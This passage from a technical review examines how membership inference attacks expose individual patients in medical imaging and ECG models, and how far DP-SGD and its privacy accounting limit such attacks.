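These percentages are relative. The average record had a 1% chance of being in the riskiest 1%, a Medicaid record had about a 2.3% chance, and a mammogram with suspicious findings had about a 13% chance. Most records in every over-represented group were outside the riskiest 1%. Even a record among the riskiest 1% in its dataset can have a modest attack AUC, so an attack on it wouldn't necessarily succeed.

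The researchers think group size is part of the explanation. Most of the strongly over-represented groups made up less than 20% of a dataset's records, and smaller groups tended to be more over-represented, although the correlation was weak to moderate. They also caution that the differences between racial groups in EMBED may reflect differences in breast density.

A foundation model's output often reveals a patient's sex, age and race, but Askari and Golnari found that this didn't make the patient easier to single out. On CheXpert, how clearly the output revealed these attributes had almost no correlation with a patient's exposure (at most 0.035 in either direction). Removing most of the demographic information that a linear model could read from the output didn't weaken the attack.

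Patients with many findings, rare findings or images unlike anyone else's were more exposed. This fits the mammography result, since a suspicious finding is rare in a screening dataset and may make the image unusual. But these characteristics explained less than a third of the variation in exposure between patients, so a hospital could not reliably identify its exposed patients by looking for unusual cases.

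### Attacks with part of a record

An attacker may have only part of the target record. Knolle and colleagues simulated this on two datasets by setting the missing values to zero before querying the model. For MIMIC-IV-ED, they kept 20 of the 64 inputs: age, sex, the vital signs and pain score taken on arrival, the urgency rating, and whether the patient had complained of symptoms such as chest pain or a cough. In another test, they kept only the 10 inputs that best predict admission. For PTB-XL, they kept either a short stretch of the ECG or just one of its 12 leads.

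The attack generally became weaker, but some patients still had a high attack AUC, even when the attacker had only the 20 basic facts or the single lead. So an attacker could succeed against some people without a complete hospital file. However, the 20 facts include the blood pressure, temperature and heart rate from one visit, which someone who knew the patient but had no access to the notes would not have.

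### An attack on two public models

The audit's scores come from models that the researchers trained themselves. Knolle and colleagues also attacked two existing models from TorchXRayVision, a public library of chest X-ray classifiers. One was trained on CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital, and the other on MIMIC-CXR, from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They used RMIA with a third model from the library as the only reference model, so they didn't have to train any models. The attack can run efficiently on a computer without a graphics processor.

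The researchers tested each model on 25,000 radiographs from each hospital. For the CheXpert model, they counted the Stanford images as members and the others as non-members, and for the MIMIC-CXR model they did the reverse. For comparison records, they reused the model's outputs on other targets, so the attack needed no additional queries. The attack AUC was 0.61 against the CheXpert model and 0.65 against the MIMIC-CXR model.

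These figures may partly measure how well the attack distinguishes the two hospitals, because every member came from one and every non-member from the other. Hospitals differ in equipment, patients and the way they label images, so a model may be more confident about any image from the hospital that supplied its training data, including images it was not trained on.

The experiment rules out the possibility that Stanford's images were just easier to classify. In that case, the attack would have looked successful against the CheXpert model but scored below 0.5 against the other one. It scored above 0.5 against both, so each model favoured images from its own hospital. To find out how much of this is due to membership, researchers would need to compare members with patients from the same hospital whose images the developers left out of training.

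Knolle and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not comparable with standard tests, but they argue that a real attacker would face the same mixture of sources. This is true of an insurer with applicants from many places, for whom even the hospital could be useful, but not of an attacker who already knows which hospital the target attended. That attacker starts from a higher prior but learns nothing from the hospital signal.

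### The case that the threat is weak

Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 13 well-known attacks and concluded that membership inference is a weak threat in practice. Besides asking what membership would reveal, they set four conditions that an attack should meet at the same time:

- The target model is not overfitted, meaning that its accuracy is at most 10 percentage points higher on training data than on new data.
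- The target model's accuracy is within 5% of the best published result, since nobody would deploy a much worse one.
- At least 95% of the records that the attack flags are members, assuming a prior of 10%.
- The attack costs less than training the target model did.

The papers that introduced these attacks tested them on 61 combinations of attack and dataset, but many left out figures that Jebreel and colleagues needed for their review. Of the combinations they could judge, 10 of 37 met the first condition and 12 of 50 met the second. They counted 16 of the 61 as reliable, and none met all four conditions. LiRA and RMIA were reliable on most datasets but generally failed the other conditions. The reviewers conclude that the threat does not justify the accuracy lost to differential privacy.

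Few of these tests used medical data. Most used everyday photographs, handwritten digits, shopping records or similar material, so the review mainly shows that researchers had tested their attacks under favourable conditions. It does not establish how well the attacks would work on a well-trained medical model.

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), members of the same group, tested more realistic conditions in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, though again on non-medical data. They trained CIFAR-10 models with the original LiRA settings, with stronger measures against overfitting, and with those measures plus transfer learning, which starts from a model already trained on other images. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 10.3%, 2.7% and 0.5% of members respectively. The same changes also raised accuracy on new photographs, from 93.6% to 94.1% and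 then to 97.0%.

Jebreel and Sánchez also set the attack's threshold using reference models, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. Most experiments set it using the target model's own members and non-members, which gives the attacker an advantage because a real attacker doesn't know which records are members. With a prior of 10%, the share of flagged records that were members averaged 99.5%, 90.9% and 70.8% for the three kinds of model.

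The last two figures are below the review's 95% standard. However, a variant of LiRA that assumes the same spread for every record met the standard, averaging 96.7% precision against the second kind of model. It found only 0.6% of members.

### Do the patient-level results answer it?

Knolle and colleagues took explicit measures against overfitting, and their models were respectably accurate, yet some patients remained highly exposed. The review's test for overfitting compares two averages, so it can't detect a problem that affects one patient in 1,000. Pretraining did not guarantee safety either. The transformer that exposed 1 in 10 skin photographs had first trained on more than 14 million other images. We can't tell whether this pretraining reduced or increased the exposure, because there was no otherwise identical model without it for comparison.

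The reviewers fairly object that training on only half of the data in this type of experiment encourages memorization. This objection probably matters most for Fitzpatrick 17k, where half is about 8,000 photographs, and less for CheXpert, where half is more than 100,000 radiographs.

The next table compares the audit's scores with the 95% requirement. It assumes that the two bell curves have equal width and that the attacker sets the threshold so that only 0.1% of models trained without the patient's data would give a false positive.

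| Patient's attack AUC | Share of models trained on the patient in which the attack finds them | Probability of membership after a positive, prior 0.5% | Same, prior 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 26% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 34% | 92% |
| 0.95 | 22% | 53% | 96% |
| 0.99 | 58% | 74% | 98% |

A positive answer for a patient with an attack AUC of 0.95 thus only just meets the review's standard. The attack would still fail to detect that patient in 78% of the models trained on their data, which is more often than "near-perfect" suggests. The calculation also favours the attacker because it assumes that the curves and the threshold are exactly right. Jebreel and Sánchez found that thresholds from reference models often miss the intended false-positive rate.

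Computing time is a weaker objection for models this small. The review rates any attack that needs two or more additional models as computationally demanding. But Knolle and colleagues estimate that repeating all of their experiments, which involved well over 1,000 models, would take about 900 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, or a little over five weeks. An attacker interested in one dataset would need only a fraction of that time, and would probably find suitable medical data harder to get.

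Still, the study does not demonstrate a single attack that meets all of the review's conditions. The low-resource attack on the public models had modest success, some of which may come from the hospital signal. The near-perfect scores come from the audit, where the researchers had 200 models and knew which patients' data had been used to train each one.

### The attacker has one target model

The audit identifies the patients who tend to be exposed when someone trains this kind of model on this kind of data. An attacker has only one target model and may not know which patients are exposed, so a positive result is much less convincing evidence that a patient was in the training data.

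Suppose that an attack has an AUC of 0.99 on one patient in 1,000 and 0.5 on everyone else. Each target has a 10% prior probability of being in the training data, and the attack wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members in both groups. If the attacker knows that the target is one of the exposed patients, a positive result is correct 98% of the time. If the attacker can't tell the two groups apart, a positive result is correct only about 15% of the time, because most positives are random errors about patients on whom the attack does no better than chance.

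An attacker with one downloaded reference model is in the second position. An attacker who can train hundreds of reference models, some with the target record and some without it, can estimate both bell curves and how far apart they are. But those curves depend on the attacker's own data. An ECG that looks unique in that data may have several similar ECGs in the hospital's training set, and the hospital's model would then be less likely to memorize it.

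Even with the same data, the list of exposed records changes between runs. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated their whole CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with different random seeds. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, any two runs shared about half their flagged photographs. Across the 12 runs, LiRA flagged 4,833 photographs at least once but only 367 every time.

The ranking of photographs from most to least exposed was more stable, with a correlation of about 0.83 between runs. On average, 330 of the top 500 photographs in one run were also in the top 500 of another, and most of the rest fell just outside it. If medical data behaves the same way, an audit can identify a broad group of patients at higher risk, but exactly which patients rank in the top 1% will depend partly on chance.

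*Lost in the Averages* (2024) argues that a record's risk depends on the particular dataset and model released, and that averaging over many training sets hides this. In its experiments on classifiers and synthetic data generators, averaging wrongly rated a substantial number of records as low risk. Knolle and colleagues average over 200 random halves of the patients, so their scores could have the same problem. A patient who looks safe across the 200 models may still be exposed by the model that the hospital puts online.

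## What does DP-SGD do, and what limit does it set on an attacker?

An audit can show that an attack works on some patients, but it can't show that the others are safe, because a stronger attack or another training run might expose them. Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure that limits what any attack, including one not yet invented, can achieve against any record. The limit is the same for the most unusual patient as for a typical one.

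### What differential privacy requires

LiRA works because models trained with a record behave differently from models trained without it. Differential privacy requires these two groups of models to be hard to tell apart. Suppose a hospital could train its model with or without one patient's ECG, keeping the rest of the data the same. Training involves random choices, so either dataset could produce many different models, each with some probability. Training is differentially private if including the ECG hardly changes those probabilities.

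The standard version of DP-SGD comes from Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. They use the following definition. A training algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that are identical except that one contains an extra record, and for any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

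The inequality has to hold whichever of the two datasets has the extra record. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. One record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and almost 3,000 times as likely at ε = 8.

The parameter δ allows for results that break this ratio, and it has to be very small. An algorithm that published each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise revealed nothing, would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0. With δ = 10⁻⁵ and a dataset the size of CheXpert (about 224,000 radiographs), it would publish about two radiographs on average. Abadi and colleagues therefore recommend a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records.

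An algorithm can satisfy the definition only by adding randomness. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, give the example of publishing a group's average cholesterol level. The publisher adds random noise large enough to hide any one person's value but small enough to leave the average useful. DP-SGD similarly adds noise to the averages used in training.

If a hospital puts a model online, DP-SGD's privacy guarantee covers every prediction the model will ever make, however many queries an attacker submits, because further processing of the trained model can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the training data again. The guarantee also holds whatever the attacker knows, even if they have the model's parameters, the training code and every training record except the one being tested.

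### The algorithm

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent trains a model in many small steps. At each step it calculates the gradient of the loss on a random batch of records. The gradient has one number per parameter and gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the algorithm moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. A record that the model gets badly wrong, such as a rare condition or a mislabelled image, usually has a large gradient and can move the parameters towards values that fit it.

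DP-SGD changes how the algorithm calculates each step. Let $N$ be the number of records, $L$ the intended batch size, $C$ the clipping norm, $\sigma$ the noise multiplier and $\eta$ the learning rate (the step size). One step goes as follows:

1. **Sample.** Include each record in the batch independently with probability $q = L/N$. The actual batch size therefore varies around $L$.
2. **Calculate a gradient for each example.** For every record $i$ in the batch, compute its own gradient $g_i$. Ordinary training needs only the average.
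3. **Clip.** If the length of $g_i$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds $C$, scale it down to length $C$. Leave shorter gradients alone. In symbols, $\bar g_i = g_i / \max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / C)$.
4. **Add noise.** Sum the clipped gradients and add an independent Gaussian random number, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma C$, to every entry of the sum.
5. **Average.** Divide the noisy sum by $L$.
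6. **Update.** Multiply the result by $\eta$ and subtract it from the parameters.

After the last step, the developer works out the (ε, δ) guarantee for the whole run.

Clipping makes the noise effective. A raw gradient can be any size, so no fixed amount of noise is guaranteed to hide it. After clipping, adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most $C$, and the noise is scaled to $\sigma$ times that bound. Developers often clip gradients for other reasons, such as keeping training stable, but they usually clip the average, which doesn't limit how much any one patient contributes to it.

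### One step with three patients

Take a model with two parameters, a clipping norm of 1, a noise multiplier of 1 and a batch of three patients:

| Patient | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| B | (−0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (−0.6, 0) |
| C | (6, 8) | 10 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Without clipping or noise, the average gradient would be (1.9, 2.8), and almost all of it would come from patient C. The clipped gradients add up to (0.3, 1.2). If the random noise is (0.6, −0.9), the noisy sum is (0.9, 0.3), and dividing by 3 gives (0.3, 0.1). With a learning rate of 0.1, the algorithm lowers the first parameter by 0.03 and the second by 0.01.

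Without patient C, the clipped sum would have been (−0.3, 0.4). The difference is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, the same as the standard deviation of the noise. An attacker who saw the noisy sum and knew everything about patients A and B would have to detect a shift of one standard deviation from a single measurement, and could achieve an AUC of at most 0.76. Without clipping, the shift would be 10 standard deviations, and the attacker could easily tell that patient C was in the data.

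The noise in this example also hides most of what the model should learn, but only because the batch is tiny. If 3,000 patients' gradients point in roughly the same direction, their sum is about 1,000 times as large as the sum for three patients, while the noise stays the same. A model trained with DP-SGD can therefore learn patterns shared by many patients much more easily than details of one patient.

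Abadi and colleagues note that if the clipping norm is too small, the average clipped gradient may point in a very different direction from the true gradient, but a larger norm requires more noise. They suggest using the median norm of the unclipped gradients.

### Privacy accounting

A training run takes thousands of steps, and each step can reveal a little more about a record. Privacy accounting calculates the total. The simplest method adds the ε values of all the steps, and likewise the δ values, but the result is far too pessimistic because it assumes that every step gives the attacker the most revealing outcome allowed. In practice, the noise in many steps will mislead the attacker.

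Random sampling greatly reduces the total. For example, a run might have 10,000 steps, a noise multiplier of 4, and a 1% chance of including any given record in each step. When the record is included, it shifts the sum by at most a quarter of the noise's standard deviation.

- If the record were in every step, the attacker could combine all the measurements. The evidence would grow with the square root of their number, to 0.25 × √10,000 = 25 standard deviations, and the record would have no protection.
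- The record is actually in only about 100 steps. If the attacker knew which ones, the evidence would come to 0.25 × √100 = 2.5 standard deviations.
- The attacker doesn't know which ones, and has to look for a faint shift in an unknown 1% of the steps. A standard approximation, $q\sqrt{T(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1)}$ with $T$ steps, puts the evidence at only about 0.25 standard deviations.

So most of the protection in this run comes from sampling, and the attacker must not learn which batches contained the record.

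The approximation is accurate only in the limit of a very long run, so it is not a guarantee. Abadi and colleagues solved this with the moments accountant, which starts from the privacy loss, the logarithm of how many times more likely a given result is with the record than without it. The loss is random because it depends on the noise. The accountant calculates upper bounds on the loss's moments (averages of its exponential at different scales) for each step, adds them up over all steps, and converts the total into a value of ε for the chosen δ.

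For the run above, with δ = 10⁻⁵, the moments accountant gives ε = 1.26, whereas the best general theorem available before it gave 9.34. Quadrupling the number of steps raises the accountant's figure only to 2.55, because ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. The value of ε also grows roughly in proportion to the sampling rate and falls as the noise multiplier rises.

Newer accountants numerically compute the whole distribution of the privacy loss instead of a few of its moments, so the ε they produce is almost exact. A recent paper can therefore report a smaller ε than an older one for the same training run, even though the model leaks just as much.

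### From ε to a limit on the attacker

For a single record, an attack's true-positive and false-positive rates are the probabilities of the answer "member" after training with the record and without it. The definition of differential privacy compares exactly these two probabilities. Applied to the answer "member", it gives

$$TPR \le e^{\varepsilon} \, FPR + \delta$$

and applied to the answer "non-member", it gives

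$$1 - FPR \le e^{\varepsilon} (1 - TPR) + \delta$$

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, add the two inequalities together. The left side becomes one plus the advantage ($TPR - FPR$), and the right side becomes $e^{\varepsilon}$ times one minus the advantage, plus $2\delta$. Solving for the advantage gives

$$\text{advantage} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}$$

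Earlier limits were weaker. Yeom and colleagues proved that the advantage is at most $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$, which limits nothing when ε is above 0.69 because it then exceeds 1. The new limit can't be improved for differentially private algorithms in general. *Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (Izzo, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that reaches it with δ = 0. A coin toss selects one of two records as the training set. The algorithm publishes the selected record with probability $1/(1+e^{-\varepsilon})$ and the other record the rest of the time. At ε = 1, an attacker who guesses that the published record is the selected one is right 73% of the time, an advantage of 0.46.

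The definition also limits how much a positive answer can change the attacker's mind. With δ = 0, it can multiply the odds of membership by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives the resulting probability for a prior $p$ as

$$P(\text{member} \mid \text{model}) \le \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\varepsilon}\,\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

Ignoring δ, the two limits are:

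| ε | Largest possible advantage | Prior of 1% can rise to | Prior of 10% can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.1% | 11% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 2.7% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.91 | 17% | 69% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 97% | 99.7% |

At ε = 1, an insurer who starts with a 1% suspicion that a blood panel was used to train a cancer model can't raise that suspicion above 2.7% with any attack, but at ε = 8 the insurer could in principle become almost certain. Jebreel and colleagues define a privacy breach as raising the probability of membership from 10% to at least 95%, which no attack can do if ε is below about 5.1.

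The limit on advantage already includes δ and always holds, but *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) shows that when δ is above zero, the attacker's belief can exceed its limit on some rare outcomes. An algorithm that occasionally publishes a whole record is an extreme case, since the attacker then knows for certain that the record was in the training data. The correction to the limit on belief depends on δ divided by the share of members that the attack finds. For an attack that finds 10% of members, a δ of 10⁻⁵ makes almost no difference.

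### Gaussian noise gives the attacker less

The table covers every algorithm that meets the definition, including artificial ones such as Izzo and colleagues' coin toss, so ε = 8 looks almost useless there. DP-SGD uses Gaussian noise, which leaks less than the worst algorithm with the same ε and δ.

The simplest case is a plain Gaussian mechanism, which publishes one number with Gaussian noise added. Dong and colleagues describe its leakage with a single parameter, $\mu$, the largest shift that one record can cause divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The attacker's task is never easier than deciding whether one measurement came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on $\mu$, both with a standard deviation of 1. At a given false-positive rate, the attack can find at most this share of members:

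$$TPR = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(FPR) + \mu\right)$$

As before, $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. Dong and colleagues call the same relationship, written in terms of the members an attack misses, the trade-off curve. It leads directly to the other two measures of success. The advantage is largest when the attacker puts the threshold halfway between the two curves, and the attack AUC follows from the formula used earlier for LiRA with two curves of equal width:

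$$\text{advantage} = 2\Phi(\mu/2) - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{attack AUC} = \Phi(\mu/\sqrt{2})$$

*A unified interpretation of the Gaussian mechanism for differential privacy* (2021) likewise shows that the whole worst-case curve depends only on the ratio of shift to noise.

To compare these figures with the general limit, we need the $\mu$ that corresponds to a given ε and δ. Dong and colleagues give an exact conversion:

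$$\delta = \Phi(b - a) - e^{\varepsilon}\,[1 - \Phi(a + b)], \qquad a = \varepsilon/\mu, \quad b = \mu/2$$

Solving this numerically for δ = 10⁻⁵ gives $\mu$ = 0.27 at ε = 1 and 1.67 at ε = 8. The limits on the attacker are then:

| ε (δ = 10⁻⁵) | μ | Advantage, any algorithm | Advantage, Gaussian | Attack AUC, Gaussian | TPR at FPR of 0.1%, any algorithm | TPR at FPR of 0.1%, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
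| 1 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.575 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 99.97% | 8% |

The last row shows how misleading a single pair of ε and δ can be. If we know only that an algorithm meets ε = 8, we can't rule out an attack that finds practically every member at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the algorithm is a plain Gaussian mechanism, the best attack finds 8% of members at that rate. With a prior of 1%, a positive answer then raises the probability of membership to about 44%. An attacker who uses a stricter threshold can be surer of each positive answer but finds even fewer members. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the attack finds 2% of members, and a positive answer raises the probability to about 67%.

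These limits apply to each record separately, so they can be compared with the scores in the audit by Knolle and colleagues. An attack AUC of 0.95, the threshold they used for the most exposed patients, requires a $\mu$ of about 2.3, or an ε of about 12. With Gaussian noise at ε = 8, no patient with a single record could score that high, but some might still reach 0.88, which is far from safe. Dong and colleagues regard a $\mu$ of 0.5 (an ε of about 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵) as reasonably private, 1 (an ε of a little over 4 at the same δ) as borderline and 3 as basically not private.

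### Why DP-SGD needs a numerical accountant

Because DP-SGD uses each record only in randomly chosen steps, it is not a plain Gaussian mechanism. Its exact curve has no simple formula, so developers have to compute it with a numerical accountant. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) computes the curve for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 steps, a noise multiplier of 9.4 and a sampling rate of about one third. The run has ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the computed curve limits an attack to finding 61% of members, whereas ε and δ alone would allow more than 99.9%.

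The curve of this run was almost identical to that of a plain Gaussian mechanism with a $\mu$ of 1.57. Gomez and colleagues found that the match is typically this close when the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps. They propose that researchers report $\mu$ instead of ε, calculated so that it never understates the leakage.

Values of ε can't be compared unless δ is the same, and researchers often set δ according to the size of their dataset. A Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ has a $\mu$ of 1.26 and is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which has a $\mu$ of 1.31. A reader who compares two medical studies by ε alone could therefore mistake the less private one for the more private.

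Even an exact curve describes the worst case. It applies to an attacker who sees the noisy gradients of every step and knows every record except the one being tested, while a hospital's users see only predictions from the finished model. How close real attacks come to the limit depends on the model. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, attacked classifiers they had trained with DP-SGD on everyday photographs. The optimal attack almost reached the theoretical limit against a linear model, but attacks on a deeper network, ResNet-18, did little better than guessing.

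### What the limit assumes

The limit is defined for two training sets that differ in one privacy unit. If the unit is a single image, the limit doesn't cover a patient who contributed several. To define the difference, Abadi and colleagues add or remove a record, whereas Humphries and colleagues replace one record with another. Replacing a record can move the clipped sum by up to $2C$ instead of $C$, so the same noise gives a weaker guarantee under that definition.

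The comparison also keeps all the other records the same, which may not be true in real attacks. The attack on the two public X-ray models, for example, may have succeeded partly by recognizing the hospital. Thousands of records together reveal the hospital, and DP-SGD isn't designed to hide it. Humphries and colleagues tested an extreme version by using a clustering algorithm to split datasets into dissimilar groups and training on only one group. Standard attacks could then identify members perfectly, even when the model had been trained with differential privacy. The guarantee still held, but the attacks were detecting the group rather than the individual record.

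An attacker can also infer a patient's diagnosis from the general pattern a medical model has learned, which can matter as much as membership. Izzo and colleagues describe a model that predicts blood pressure from biomarkers and was trained only on patients with a certain chronic disease. If the disease changes the relationship between the biomarkers and blood pressure, an attacker can check whether a person's values fit the model. A good fit suggests that the person has the disease, whether or not their record was in the training data. No training method can prevent this inference without making the model useless. Differential privacy guarantees only that including a patient's record adds little to what an attacker could have learned without it.

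Finally, the privacy accounting has to match the code that ran. Most accounting methods assume that each record has an independent chance of entering each batch, but training programs more commonly shuffle the records and use each one once per epoch (a full pass through the data). Abadi and colleagues did this for efficiency, although their analysis assumed independent sampling. The two procedures can leak different amounts of information, so an ε calculated for one is not a guarantee for the other.

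Ertan and van Dijk analyse a procedure closer to common practice, called random allocation, which assigns each record to one random step in every epoch. With $M$ steps per epoch and $E$ epochs, they prove that an attack's advantage is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{(1+c)^{E}-1}}{2}, \qquad c = \frac{e^{1/\sigma^2}-1}{M}$$

Here $c$ measures how much one epoch can reveal about a record.

For 100 epochs of 100 steps with a noise multiplier of 4, the same scale as the earlier example, the limit is 0.13. If the record is equally likely to be a member or a non-member beforehand, no attack can be right more than 56.5% of the time. The proof requires the program to add noise even when a batch is empty, and to divide by the intended batch size, because the actual size depends on the data. It also rules out batch normalization, a common component of image classifiers, which mixes the records in a batch so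 that one patient's record affects other patients' gradients. Group normalization, which treats each record separately, is a possible replacement.

Developers also have to account for training runs that they discard, because each run uses the patients' data. Abadi and colleagues include the runs used to choose settings in the total privacy loss. A program with a mistake in the clipping or the noise can report a small ε even though the model leaks more than that ε allows.

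Readers of medical studies often can't check any of this. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, reviewed 74 studies and listed the accounting method for 29 that used DP-SGD. For 8 of the 29, the method was not available.

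## Does DP-SGD stop the attacks on imaging models?

DP-SGD has weakened most of the attacks tried on medical imaging models. But many of those attacks measure average leakage across all patients, so we can't infer much from their failure about the few most exposed patients. Knolle and colleagues provide the most useful evidence because they measured how protection affected each patient separately.

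### Protected mammogram and ECG models

Knolle and colleagues trained models with differential privacy on two of their seven datasets, EMBED and PTB-XL. The EMBED models rate breast density from mammograms. PTB-XL contains ECGs rather than images, but the experiment was the same. At each privacy level, they repeated their patient-by-patient audit on 200 protected models. They set δ to one divided by the number of records.

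The training algorithm was DP-Adam, which clips gradients and adds noise in the same way as DP-SGD but then adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. The adjustment uses only the noisy gradients, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

Patients' attack scores fell as ε got smaller and protection got stronger, and the researchers report that this held for all patients, however unusual their data. In most settings, no patient's score exceeded the limit implied by the record-level guarantee, even though many patients had contributed several records.

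The protected models are a poor guide to how much diagnostic accuracy a hospital would lose by using DP-SGD. The researchers chose the learning rate from 20 random trials at ε = 100 and used it at every privacy level. They also left out weight decay and parameter averaging, which they had used for the unprotected models. They expect tuning each privacy level separately would improve the diagnoses.

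They conclude that stopping the attack for everyone requires stronger protection than earlier work had suggested, and that the privacy guarantee has to cover each patient rather than each record. Their evidence includes a result at ε = 1.

### Why did some patients exceed the limit?

At ε = 1, the attack AUC for some patients was above the record-level limit. Knolle and colleagues expected this because the guarantee applies to individual records, and a patient may have contributed many.

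The explanation is sound in principle. The experiment put all of a patient's records into a model's training data or left them all out. In EMBED, training sets with and without a given woman therefore differ by about 19 mammograms on average, whereas the limit is calculated for a difference of one. Two similar mammograms can push the model in the same direction and shift the clipped sum twice as far as one would. With plain Gaussian noise at ε = 1, doubling the shift raises the limit on the attack AUC from about 0.57 to 0.64.

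*Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) shows that training on a patient's past records also shifts the model's predicted probabilities for that patient's later records, which were not in the training data. This happened even for some records made after the patient's health had changed. The finding does not establish how much of this effect would remain with the noise added at ε = 1.

But measurement error could also have put patients above the limit. A calculation that is not in the paper, using the Gaussian formula and the researchers' δ, gives a limit at ε = 1 of about 0.57 for EMBED and 0.58 for PTB-XL. The researchers' own limits account for the random sampling of records and may differ slightly. Either way, the limit is close to 0.5, so a small error is enough to put a patient above it.

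Each score compares $n_1 = 100$ models trained with the record to $n_0 = 100$ models trained without it. Hanley and McNeil's standard formula gives the standard error of an AUC of θ:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-\theta^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{n_1 n_0}}, \qquad Q_1 = \frac{\theta}{2-\theta}, \quad Q_2 = \frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}$$

For a record that leaks nothing, θ is 0.5, both $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are 1/3, and the standard error is 0.041. Knolle and colleagues cite the same formula but print it with $Q_1 = \theta/(1-\theta)$ and with θ instead of θ² in one term. Their version gives 0.076 and grows without bound as θ approaches 1, so the differences are probably misprints. Calculating the standard error directly from LiRA's two bell curves also gives about 0.04.

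The EMBED limit is therefore less than two standard errors above 0.5. A patient with a single image that leaks nothing would exceed it about 4% of the time. A patient's score is the highest among their images, so a patient with many images has more chances to exceed the limit. If the errors for 19 images were independent, the highest score would average about 0.57, equal to the limit, and about half of patients would exceed it without any leakage.

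The errors are not independent, because the same 200 models score all of a woman's images, and a model that happens to be confident about one view of a breast is likely to be confident about her other views. If the errors for all of her images were identical, the share would drop back to 4%.

| Dataset | Records per patient | Approximate limit at ε = 1 | Patients above the limit if nothing leaks |
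|---|---|---|---|
| EMBED | 18.5 | 0.57 | between 4% and about 50% |
| PTB-XL | 1.2 | 0.58 | about 2% |

Measurement error would also explain why the excess appeared only at ε = 1. At ε = 8, the limit is close to 0.9, about nine standard errors above 0.5, so chance alone would almost never reach it. But the multiple-records explanation fits this pattern as well, because real attacks often score far below a loose limit.

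Checking whether patients with more images exceed the limit more often wouldn't settle the matter, since both explanations predict that they do. Several other tests would help:

- **Assign membership at random.** Askari and Golnari did this for their own audit of chest X-ray models. Repeating it on the protected models would show how many patients exceed the limit by chance, and a clearly larger share under the real assignment would point to leakage.
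- **Split the models.** The researchers could use half of the models to find each patient's highest-scoring image and the other half to score that image. The score would then no longer benefit from having been the luckiest of many.
- **Train more models.** With 800 models instead of 200, the standard error would halve. An excess due to error would shrink, but one due to leakage would remain.
- **Guarantee privacy for patients.** If patients still exceeded a correctly calculated patient-level limit, the cause would have to be measurement error or a fault in the code.

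The highest score among 360,000 images would be about 0.68 if none leaked anything, and about 0.74 if every image leaked as much as the record-level guarantee allows. A patient's score well above 0.74 would be strong evidence that leakage from several of their records had combined.

### Brain scans

Apart from this audit, there is little evidence on membership inference against protected imaging models. The review by Mohammadi and colleagues lists 19 tests of attacks on medical models with differential privacy. Nine involved membership inference, and only two of those appear to concern images, one chest X-rays and the other chest CT scans.

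*Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Regression Models for Neuroimaging* (Gupta, Stripelis and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment that attacked models that estimate a person's age from a brain MRI. Doctors are interested in these estimates because a brain that looks much older than its owner may be an early sign of neurological disease. The models were trained on scans from 7,312 healthy participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study.

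The researchers tested two models, one that processes the whole scan at once and one that processes it slice by slice. Their average errors were 3.1 and 2.9 years on new scans, but only 1.4 and 0.8 years on the training scans, so both models were clearly overfitted.

These models return an age instead of a probability, so the attacker has no confidence value but can compare the estimated age with the true one. A small error suggests that the scan was in the training data. Gupta and colleagues trained an attack classifier on 1,500 known members and 1,500 known non-members, which is more information than most attackers would have. Using only the estimated and true ages, the classifier was right 76% of the time for the whole-scan model and 82% for the slice model, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the model's gradients improved accuracy by less than two percentage points.

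An attacker who doesn't know any members can train a reference model instead. With this approach and access to the gradients, the attack was right 72% and 74% of the time.

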